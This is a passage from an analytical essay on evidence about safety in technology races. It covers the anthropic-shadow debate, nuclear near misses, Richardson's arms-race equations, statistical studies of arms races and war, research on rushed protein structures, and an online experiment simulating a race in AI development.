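The argument matters for some real safety assessments. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle accelerator could trigger a collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would destroy the Earth. They thought not, because cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without triggering one. Ćirković and colleagues reply that the Earth's survival gives no reassurance, since nobody could have observed anything else. They prefer the method in Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday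 catastrophe?* (2005), which relies on when the Earth formed. If such collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would seldom survive long enough to produce any. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that collapses are rare.

If the same reasoning applies to races, historians can't learn anything about the risk of extinction from five safe endings, because any surviving historian would find them whether the risk per race had been 1 percent or 67 percent. Ćirković and colleagues don't extend the reasoning to races, and they write that researchers can generally learn little about human-made hazards from the statistics of deep history.

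### Survival as evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion. Thomas points out that the formula takes a known risk and gives the record that survivors are likely to find, whereas anyone estimating the risk knows the record and has to infer the risk from it.

Thomas builds up to the supervolcano example by changing an ordinary coin toss one step at a time. Jacob tosses a coin of unknown bias many times, and four tosses in ten land heads. He should conclude that the chance of heads is about 0.4.

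Suppose Jacob also has a dog that barks with a known probability each time it sees heads, and it stays quiet throughout. Its silence is more likely if there were few heads. But Jacob has already counted the heads, and given that count, the silence is equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so he should ignore it when estimating the bias.

The next case replaces heads with eruptions on Earth and barks with fatal eruptions, and Jill watches from Mars, where there is no danger. Her evidence has the same structure as Jacob's, so she should estimate the chance of an eruption from the frequency she sees. The last case adds Jack, who lives on Earth and would not exist if any eruption had been fatal. Jack and Jill can share all their evidence about the two planets, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why being Jack should be more likely at one eruption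 rate than at another, so if Jill should trust the observed frequency, Jack should too.

The numbers from the 5.5 example show how this can be true even though survivors tend to see few eruptions. Suppose that nine in ten eruptions are fatal, and that Jack looks back over eleven periods and finds one eruption. He wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in eleven or one in two.

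| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Which chance it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 10% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Among survivors, a single eruption in eleven periods is evidence of a higher rate. But survival is much stronger evidence of a low rate. Together, the two pieces of evidence give the same 72 to 1 that Jacob would get from one head in eleven tosses. Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect, like that of a doctor who reads a test result without considering how common the disease is.

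The two sides disagree about the first row. Ćirković and colleagues take the existence of observers as given before looking at the record, so survival cannot count as evidence of anything. One could defend this by supposing the universe contains a vast number of planets. Even if the chance of an eruption were one in two everywhere, some planets would then have survivors with one eruption in their past, so their existence is no surprise. Thomas argues that Jack knows something more specific, that life on this planet has lasted, which was unlikely if eruptions were frequent.

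Thomas admits that the reply depends on a disputed choice about how people should reason when chance determines how many observers exist. Some theories would require Jill to depart from the known chances. Thomas objects that ordinary reasoning about a coin would then depend on whether the toss affects how many people ever live. That is a serious drawback, and Thomas's argument seems stronger. Thomas also concedes that it is hard to work out exactly what Ćirković and colleagues claim, so the reply partly addresses a reconstruction of their argument.

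Survivorship bias is still a danger when researchers choose their sample by its outcome. In Thomas's example, David finds ten people who eat a Mediterranean diet and have reached 100, and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had already reached 100. If he had picked the ten at random in their youth and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. A historian who studies only races with well-preserved archives makes a similar mistake, and can avoid it by listing races when they begin and following all of them.

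For five races, the philosophical dispute over whether survival counts as evidence is mostly about whether a ratio should be 1.6 or 1. The dispute matters more for very high risks. If survival does count, five safe endings favour a risk of 1 percent over one of 67 percent by about 240 to 1.

People who find this too reassuring may have other reasons for thinking an activity dangerous. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months and then declares the hobby safe. Suppose a friend believes, at odds of 99 to 1, that each session carries a 10 percent chance of death rather than 0.1 percent. Twelve sessions without an accident should reduce those odds to about 28 to 1. The friend should be less confident that the hobby is so dangerous, but should still tell the juggler to stop. Dynomight similarly thinks that 62 years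 without nuclear war should modestly lower estimates of the risk.

### Disasters that leave historians behind

Historians can often ignore the dispute, because few of the disasters feared by racers would have killed everyone. The formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives the following results when P is 0.1.

| Chance that humanity survives the disaster | Overconfidence parameter |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 |
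| 90% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 9.1 |

A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed an enormous number of people, but it would very probably have left many survivors, who would have known that it had happened. The same is true of most pandemics that an escaped germ weapon could cause. If the chance of human survival was 90 percent or more, even someone who rejects Thomas's reply should raise an estimate based on the record by only about a tenth.

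Thomas's reply would also apply to the objection that a nuclear war would leave far fewer historians, so that a historian picked at random from all possible histories would probably come from a peaceful one. If war cut the number of historians to a tenth, the calculation would be the same as for a 10 percent chance of survival, and historians in a peaceful world would still have to count the peace as evidence that war was unlikely.

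Ignition of the atmosphere is the clearest case of a feared disaster that no one would have survived to study. Later measurements of nitrogen fusion are good evidence about that danger, whatever one thinks of the anthropic shadow. Ćirković and colleagues recommend a similar approach for natural hazards. For example, astronomers can estimate the danger from passing stars by studying the Sun's neighbourhood, without relying on the Earth's history.

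### Counting near misses

Because disasters are so rare, researchers also study near misses. Martin Hellman, an engineer who writes about nuclear risk, compares 66 years without nuclear war to 66 coin tosses that all landed tails. If no coin teetered on its edge before falling, meaning that war never came close, the record would support the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, who thought the risk small. If some did, it would support Robert McNamara, who thought the risk larger. Hellman considers 1962 a clear case of teetering, since President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

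*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London research institute Chatham House, collects cases of near nuclear use. In one of the best-known incidents, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to warn the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. According to Nautilus, two of the submarine's three senior officers thought an all-out attack had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

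Most disasters require several things to go wrong. Near misses help historians estimate how likely the early steps are, but they leave the last step nearly as uncertain as before. Suppose a mistaken launch requires a false alarm, officers who believe it, and a decision to fire. If the files show 40 false alarms, four that officers believed, and no launches, a historian can estimate that officers believe about one false alarm in ten. But only those four cases bear on the decision to fire, and four cases without a launch are compatible with any chance of firing up to about 53 percent.

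The length of the list also depends on how broadly a near miss is defined and on who keeps records. An air force that reports every dropped tool will have more near misses on file than one that reports nothing, even though the first is probably safer. Even a broad definition may yield too few cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that forecasters would need many instances of nuclear use and near misses to calibrate their estimates of such low probabilities, and that only a handful of crises since 1945 have made nuclear use even remotely plausible.

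Estimates that look reasonable one at a time can be implausible together. Suppose a historian studies ten near misses and gives each a 25 percent chance of having ended in nuclear war. The chance of escaping all ten is 0.75^10, or about 6 percent. The world may have been that lucky, but the historian should suspect that the estimates are too high. At 2 percent each, the chance of escaping all ten would be 82 percent, more than 14 times as high. At about 7 percent each, it would be about 50 percent.

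The estimates need not all be too high by the same amount. Kennedy knew more about 1962 than a historian can learn about most false alarms, and a single episode with even odds of war is consistent with a peaceful record. The ten episodes may also have had something in common, such as leaders who were determined not to start a nuclear war on doubtful evidence. In that case, the historian was wrong to treat the escapes as independent.

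An anthropic shadow would produce the same pattern, but it is a poor explanation for nuclear near misses. It would mean that each estimate is correct and that survivors are in one of the few histories where everything turned out well. Many of the near misses, though, could have ended in a single accidental explosion or a limited exchange, which would have left nearly everyone alive. If the high estimates were right, survivors should expect at least one or two such disasters in their past, and there are none.

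### Luck in nuclear history

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, credited the peaceful end of the missile crisis to "plain dumb luck". The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who also worked on the Chatham House report, argues in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020) that military and political leaders have long acknowledged luck, while scholars have left it out. He says their work suffers from a "survivability bias". Scholars who assume that deterrence and careful management kept the peace will see every year without a nuclear war as further proof that these work, even if war was only narrowly avoided.

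Pelopidas has tried to identify luck in the historical record. He told CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, that the researchers first separate cases in which perfect control prevented an unwanted explosion from cases that required something else. They then classify the cases of luck and document them through archives and interviews. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a European Union summary of the project, reports that technical failures and breaches of protocol have sometimes averted catastrophe. A case in which an officer prevented a launch by disobeying a rule would count against the claim that the rules kept the world safe.

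This is good evidence against perfect control, but it doesn't show how large the danger was. Perhaps someone other than Arkhipov would have agreed to fire the torpedo, or perhaps nearly any officer in his place would have refused. B-59's safe return doesn't show which is more likely, but historians could learn something about this from the decisions of other submarine officers that week.

Accidents with nuclear weapons provide a better check, because there were many of them. Arms Control Wonk (2019) describes one in September 1980 near Damascus, Arkansas, when a workman dropped a nine-pound socket down the silo of a Titan II missile and punctured its fuel tank. The fuel exploded and threw the silo's 740-ton cover 200 feet into the air. The missile's nine-megaton warhead landed about 100 feet from the entry gate and did not go off. If there had been thirty accidents about this severe, each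 with a one in ten chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of avoiding an explosion in all thirty would have been only 4 percent. The safety features probably kept the risk per accident below one in ten, but the record is also consistent with a risk of one in a hundred, which would give a 74 percent chance of no explosions.

Gavin and Pelopidas disagree more about which mistake is worse than about the facts. Gavin warns against exaggerating a danger that has not materialised in decades, and Pelopidas warns against taking credit for escapes that nobody controlled. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experts on the probability of nuclear war, also treats the relative importance of chance and policy as an open question.

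### Weapons already in service

Most recorded nuclear near misses involved weapons that armed forces had already deployed, whereas the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model comes from the winner's project itself. The accident at Damascus, Arkansas, happened about two decades after the missile gap, when nobody was racing to build the first intercontinental missile. It is evidence about the danger of keeping an arsenal, which would exist even if the arsenal's builders had not rushed.

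Haste during a race can cause accidents years later if engineers settle for a dangerous design and the armed forces keep using it. In the Damascus accident, a falling socket destroyed a missile, which a sound design should have prevented. A list of near misses is not enough to connect that accident to a race. A historian would have to find out when engineers accepted the weakness, whether they knew of a safer design, and whether they rejected it because it would have taken longer.

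Near misses with deployed weapons are more relevant to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of premature deployment. The model implies that historians should examine incidents from a weapon's first years of service. If a state deployed one weapon while a rival was close in the race and a similar weapon when it felt secure, a historian could compare the two weapons' early accidents.

For models in which the danger arises during development, the relevant near misses are laboratory accidents, failed tests and devices that engineers could not certify as safe, such as South Africa's first. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so a single programme may have enough of them for a comparison. Suppose that a programme recorded 20 serious incidents in the two years when its managers thought a rival was close, and eight in the two years after they learned that it was not. If the underlying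 rate had stayed the same, 20 or more of the 28 incidents would fall in the first period only about 2 percent of the time. The historian would still have to check that the programme did a similar amount of hazardous work in both periods, and that its staff were equally willing to report incidents.

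## Statistical studies of many races

Counting incidents within one programme avoids some of the difficulties of comparing different races, but it covers only one race. There have been too few risky technology races for ordinary statistics, so researchers who want large samples have to study something similar. Political scientists have compared hundreds of disputes between states, some of which followed an arms race, but their data record wars rather than accidents caused by haste. Economists have studied thousands of races among scientists and firms, but in these the loser usually loses little, and most mistakes can be corrected later.

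### Richardson's equations

The mathematical study of arms races began with Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and wanted to know what had caused it. He described the armaments of two countries, x and y, with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the first country's armaments grow. This rate rises with the rival's arms (ky) and falls with the country's own (−ax), an effect Richardson called fatigue. The constant g stands for grievances, which lead the country to arm regardless of how many arms either side has. The second equation describes the other country in the same way.

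If fatigue is strong enough compared with the two countries' reactions to each other (ab greater than kl), the build-up levels off. When the countries are identical, each ends up with an arsenal of g/(a − k). With g at 10 and a at 1, that is 20 if k is 0.5 and 100 if k is 0.9. If k is greater than a, both arsenals grow without limit. Richardson thought such a race could end in war, though the equations fit a race that ends in bankruptcy equally well.

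Richardson tested the equations on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, and counted its exponential growth as support. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains why this support is weak. Spending would also grow exponentially if each side's arms industry pushed it up regardless of what the other side did, or if both sides were responding to a third country. The fatigue term is just as ambiguous, because economic exhaustion, the speed at which a country approaches a planned level of arms, and bureaucratic inertia all produce the same equation. Historians who argue about action and reaction face the same identification problem, and a longer run of spending figures doesn't solve it.

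Later researchers fitted the equations to many other pairs of countries, and *Econometrics and Arms Races* (Rattinger, 1976) reviewed the problems with this work. A researcher has to decide whether to count money or missiles, how long a country takes to respond, and which other factors to include. The equations may then fail to fit because one of these decisions was wrong, or fit only because the researcher tried many combinations. Smith reports that most surveys of the field find limited evidence for any stable pair of equations. India and Pakistan looked like an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

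This poor record is only weak evidence against the race models. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", whereas competitors in the race models weigh the danger against the prize. His equations also include neither a finishing line nor precautions that a competitor could skip.

### Whether arms races lead to war

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) asked whether a serious dispute between two great powers was more likely to end in war if the powers had been racing beforehand. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending to calculate how fast it was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two growth rates and treated a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

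Other researchers soon questioned Wallace's figures. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined great-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 with a revised index and different coding rules. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and almost 77 percent of the wars had no such build-up before them. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the disagreement by combining different measures of an arms race with different lists of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, though much weaker than Wallace had found. The table includes one of Sample's versions, which uses Diehl's measure. Diehl's counts are calculated from his percentages and a total of 86 disputes.

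| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's result is compatible with Sample's. If arms races made no difference, at least three of Diehl's 12 disputes would still end in war about a quarter of the time, so he could not rule out chance. But 12 disputes are also too few to rule out an effect as large as the one Sample found. Her larger list of disputes makes chance an unlikely explanation. Even in her data, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war.

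Much of Wallace's evidence came from the two world wars, which he divided into disputes between pairs of countries. If two three-country alliances build up their arms and then fight each other, a researcher who counts pairs of enemies will record nine arms races that led to war. If half of all disputes end in war regardless of arms races, nine independent disputes would all end in war only once in 512 tries, but a single war involving all six countries would happen half the time. Sample found that removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference to her results, so double counting does not explain the whole association between arms races and war. It could still make results from a much smaller collection unreliable, such as a list of races between the superpowers.

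Wallace's index had a different fault, which was that it multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so fast growth on one side could make up for slow growth on the other. Growth rates of 11 percent on both sides give a score of 121, and rates of 30 and 4 percent give 120, although a country whose spending grows by 4 percent a year is hardly racing. The index also does not measure which side is ahead. Two countries that each increase their spending by 10 percent get the same score whether their arsenals are equal or one is twenty times the size of the other, yet in the race models this gap is one of the main influences on how much care the competitors take. Researchers who compile a list of technology races will also have to define a race, and they should do so before they look at how each one ended, because a small change in the definition can reclassify enough cases to change the result.

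The association may not be causal. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998), a response to Sample, called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, a quarrel over territory led two governments both to arm and to fight. The lists also contain only disputes. If some arms races deter countries from starting disputes, the lists omit those successes and make arms races look more dangerous than they are.

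According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Sample also found that arms races were not associated with more conflict when they involved nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. This does not count against the prediction that enmity makes races more dangerous, because bitter rivals may be so likely to fight anyway that an arms race adds little to the risk. Even a perfect estimate of how often arms races lead to war would not show whether they made anyone less careful with the weapons.

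The method also needs cases in which the outcome occurred. A similar table of risky technology races would show no shared catastrophes in either column, so researchers would have to count something more common, such as skipped checks or poor workmanship.

### Races to solve protein structures

The best data of this sort come from structural biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists study this shape because it helps explain what the protein does and how a drug might bind to it. A laboratory usually grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and works out an arrangement of atoms that fits the resulting pattern. It then deposits this structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Laboratories tend to keep their projects secret, so one may not know that another is working on the same protein until a competing structure appears.

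Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to study how competition affects the quality of the work. In their model a scientist decides how long to spend on a project, and the value of publishing it is

discount for delay × potential × quality × expected share of the credit.

More time improves quality but reduces the expected share of the credit, because a rival may publish first. Potential is the amount of attention that a perfect structure would attract. It multiplies everything else, so higher potential gives a scientist without rivals no reason to hurry. But promising projects attract rivals, so Hill and Stein predict that scientists will rush the most important projects and do them worst.

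Scientists in this model also spend less time on a project if the first team gets much more credit than the second, or if rivals tend to start at about the same time. These conditions resemble enmity and closeness in the race models. Hill and Stein could not test either effect directly, because the archive let them observe differences only in how likely a project was to have a rival.

Nobody recorded how much competition each laboratory expected, so Hill and Stein inferred it from the protein's potential. They measured potential by predicting how often other researchers would cite each structure in its first three years, using only facts available beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions account for only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, but races were more common for structures with higher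 predicted potential. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a losing team had already deposited its own version by the time the winner's became public. About 10 percent of structures at the 90th percentile of potential were in such a race, compared with about 6 percent at the 10th percentile.

They measured speed as the time between X-raying the crystal and depositing the structure. This leaves out growing the crystal, which can be the longest step. Their quality index combines three technical scores: how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the structure fits data the scientists set aside for checking, and how much of the chain bends at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three, so a laboratory can't inflate them.

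The main sample contains 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, each the first structure deposited for its protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential took about two and a half months less than those at the 10th and scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

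Hill and Stein compared important and unimportant structures by the same lead scientist, to check whether careless scientists prefer important proteins. The difference in quality was still about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in time became too small to distinguish from chance. Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Allowing for their size reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth, although size is not the only thing that makes a protein difficult.

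Important proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at researchers with weaker incentives to race. Structural genomics consortia are large groups that aim to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, while other laboratories publish on more than four-fifths, so the consortia have much less to lose if a rival publishes first. If difficulty were the explanation, the quality of the consortia's work should fall as much on important proteins as other laboratories' does. The table, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates, compares work on proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with work on those at the 10th.

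| Researchers | Time from X-rays to deposit | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.65 standard deviations lower |
| Consortia | 1.8 months longer | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Difference | 4.3 months shorter | 0.39 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition is the difference between the two groups. If the consortia also worry a little about rivals, some of their decline in quality is due to competition and the estimate is too low. It could also be too high, if ordinary laboratories took on the harder of the important proteins. Consortium structures are smaller on average, but adjusting for size hardly changes the result.

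The consortia also finished more than a year sooner on average, without doing worse work, largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper. A historian comparing the schedules of two weapons programmes could make a bad mistake by assuming that the faster one had taken less care. Hill and Stein avoid this mistake by examining how each group's behaviour changed as competition increased.

One of their results looks unfavourable, because structures that actually ended up in a race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Hill and Stein reply that laboratories respond to the competition they expect, so the record of actual races is a very noisy measure. They then compared human proteins with those of other organisms, because human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. They estimate that this extra competition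 shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison with the consortia is more convincing, because these effects are surprisingly large for such a small increase in the chance of a race, and scientists may treat human proteins differently for other reasons.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, which 309 structural biologists completed. They asked some to imagine a project that a rival was almost certainly working on, and others a project that was very unlikely to have a rival. Biologists with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks. Their overall index of checks was 3.4 percent lower, and their plans to repeat key experiments and run additional ones were 5 to 10 percent lower. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers in several sciences, a likely rival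 shortened the expected time in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them. Fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed the larger survey, and people may not do what they say they would. But because Hill and Stein assigned the scenarios at random, the difficulty of the project can't explain the differences.

These results are good evidence for the safety-performance trade-off, at least where care takes time, and for the claim that a likely rival makes people less careful. They don't show what happens when a third or fourth competitor joins. The races studied were also secretive, so the results can't show whether openness would help.

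The same archive might allow a test of the prediction about enmity. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to penalise a paper because a rival published similar results shortly before. If scientists believe the promise, they lose less by coming second, which is what lower enmity means in the race models. A researcher could check whether structures in those journals improved more after the change than structures in journals that kept their old rules. The researcher would have to allow for scientists who chose the journals with the new policy because they had already lost a race.

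### Drug companies, disk drives and weightlifters

Studies of firms have found less consistent signs of racing. In *Racing to Invest?*, Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson (1994) examined internal research records from ten large drug companies. After they accounted for influences common to all the companies, such as new scientific opportunities, they found that a company's spending on a line of research depended little on its rivals' spending. Competitors who work on the same problem at the same time may therefore be responding to the same discovery rather than racing each other.

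*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Josh Lerner, 1997) found a more race-like pattern among disk drive makers in the 1970s and 1980s. Firms that trailed the leader were more likely than the leader to improve their drives. This supports the idea that a competitor's position affects how hard it tries, but the study looked at innovation and doesn't show whether the firms skipped tests.

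Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) observed risk-taking directly in weightlifting competitions, where lifters announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. A heavier weight improves a lifter's result if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero found that lifters just behind the leaders took greater risks than either the leaders or those far behind.

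The race models predict much the same behavior when everyone can see who is ahead and enmity is moderate. Weightlifting rankings are also public, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a failed lift doesn't harm the other lifters, so they face no shared danger, and someone who wanted only a medal would have reason to behave the same way. The finding supports the general claim that position affects risk-taking, but it can't show that the race models explain the behavior better than a simpler theory of contests.

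### From small stakes to large ones

In the race models, multiplying the values of winning, losing and disaster by the same number, even a million, does not change any competitor's choices. Someone who accepted the models could therefore learn about a race for a weapon from a race for a protein if the three values were in the same proportion in both races, but they almost certainly are not.

Suppose that skipping a check raises a competitor's chance of winning by 0.1 and its chance of failure by 0.01. If winning is worth 10, skipping the check is worthwhile as long as the harm from failure is below 100. A laboratory can still publish a slightly inaccurate structure, so the harm to it is far below 100 and it skips the check. A government that also values winning at 10, but puts the harm from a catastrophe at 1,000, does the check. Both follow the same rule, so competitors in a deadly race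 could be very careful even though biologists rush. But if the government values winning at 200, it skips the check too.

Losing a protein race does not hurt a team very much either. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost such a race received 21 percent fewer citations. If citations were all that mattered, and having no paper counted as the disaster, enmity would be only about 0.2. Competition measurably affected quality even at this low level of enmity. Fiercer rivals would not necessarily be much more reckless, because the disaster in their case would also be much worse.

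Protein races also differ from the race models in who is harmed. By one common standard, about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories show too little detail to be useful in designing drugs. This mostly harms drug developers and patients, while the laboratory keeps its credit. In the models, a disaster ruins the competitor that causes it along with everyone else, so that competitor has a reason to be careful that the biologists largely lack. For this reason, people whose own survival was at risk would probably give up less care than the biologists did.

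Mistakes in structural biology are also rarely final. Hill and Stein found that later work on the same proteins closed about three-quarters of the gap between the original structures and those they estimate the consortia would have produced. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost of such repeated work since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The field still ended up with good structures because later teams could redo the work, which would not be possible after a final catastrophe.

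People may be more careful when they know they will get no second chance, but they may also have a poorer idea of the danger. Structural biologists solve many proteins and see the quality scores, so they can learn which shortcuts do harm. Engineers on a new weapon may take a dangerous shortcut several times without any visible consequence, and so give up more safety than they realise. This bias works in the opposite direction from the bias due to who bears the harm, and nobody has measured either.

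Researchers could learn more by studying civilian races with progressively higher stakes. Hill and Stein mention the trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, in which some volunteers accidentally received half doses. They think time pressure was the likely cause. Such an error can injure people, lose the company its lead and damage confidence in the result, so it resembles a shared disaster more than a low-quality protein structure does. If competition reduced care less in vaccine trials than in structural biology, and less still where an error could kill many people, that would be some reason to expect more restraint in a race that threatened everyone. Controlled experiments can vary the stakes more precisely, but only up to the sums that experimenters can afford to pay.

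## Laboratory races

A historian who finds that the leader in a race was careless can't tell whether a close rival or high enmity was the cause. An experimenter can hold the prize, the danger and the players' information fixed, move one competitor closer to the other, and see whether anyone takes less care. The stakes are tiny, but they are known rather than guessed from memoirs, and the experimenter sets the exact chance of disaster.

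### Choosing between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran such a race online. They paired participants, and each played a company competing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned small sums each round, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe.

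The danger came at the end. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe.

The winner's maximum chance of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance.

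The table shows what each player could expect to earn, in units, if both made the same choice throughout. The last column shows how often players actually chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe almost equally often at both risk levels, though with this many players a true difference of about six percentage points could have gone undetected.

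The 10 percent group looks more reckless, but Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing how the first players behaved. South Africans made up more than two-thirds of this group and less than a quarter of the 60 percent group. In regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant.

### How firm the exploratory findings are

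They then looked for patterns they had not predicted, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The table gives their estimates as changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe.

| Condition | Odds of choosing Unsafe | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | Multiplied by 1.8 to 2.4 | Strong in the main regressions (p of 0.002 or less), but only 1.3 and borderline (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of regression |
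| The player was one step further ahead, after both had chosen Safe | Multiplied by about 0.75 | Borderline: p between 0.048 and 0.11, depending on the regression |
| The player chose Unsafe in round 1 | Multiplied by 1.2 to 1.3 | Significant only in the simplest regression |

The first result is the firmest. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 to 70 percent of the time after seeing the rival do it. But the preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a much smaller estimate, so some of the apparent copying may reflect lasting differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han also point out that people copy each other's last move in many repeated games with no finish line. Players may therefore have been retaliating rather than trying to keep up.

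The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimate in the table applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. In the same regression, when both had just chosen Unsafe, a player who was one step further ahead had about 1.2 times the odds of choosing Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that averages over all these situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though that result is borderline too.

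A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders were mostly people who had already been reckless. This could hide a real tendency for players to become more careful once they were in front. An experimenter could separate the effect of being ahead from the leaders' earlier recklessness by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players gradually imitate whichever strategy earns more. When imitation responds strongly to earnings, almost everyone chooses Unsafe at 10 and 60 percent and almost nobody does at 90. Real players' choices were less extreme. The model fits them best when imitation is so weak that a strategy earning 20 units more than another attracts a player only 55 percent of the time. Because the model needs this much randomness to match the data, it gives little support to any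 particular explanation of people's choices.

### Who suffers the setback

In the race models, a disaster harms every competitor, but in this experiment the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. The model that inspired the experiment, from Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), also limited the risk to the player who took it.

Under this rule, a player can earn more by staying just behind than by drawing level. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who does the same will tie and can expect about 7 units. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on will finish half a step behind and collect about 17 units in an average race, with no risk of losing them. A player who is behind and has no hope of winning can also choose Unsafe for the higher payoff each round without risk.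 Some of the recklessness of players who were behind may therefore have had nothing to do with catching up.

The loser's earnings did not depend on whether the winner suffered a setback, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. The experiment therefore resembles a race between rivals with maximum enmity, and it can't show what happens when enmity changes.

A small change to the rules would fix this. The experimenter could pay the loser 40 units if the winner avoided a setback, and wipe out both players' earnings if the winner did not. Ignoring the small sums earned each round, enmity would then be 0.6, because losing to a safe winner would be worth 40 percent of winning. Cutting the loser's payment to 10 units would raise enmity to 0.9 without changing the gap, the danger or the winner's prize. If players then chose Unsafe more often, the experiment would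 support the prediction about enmity more directly than any archive could.

### Catastrophes that a whole group shares

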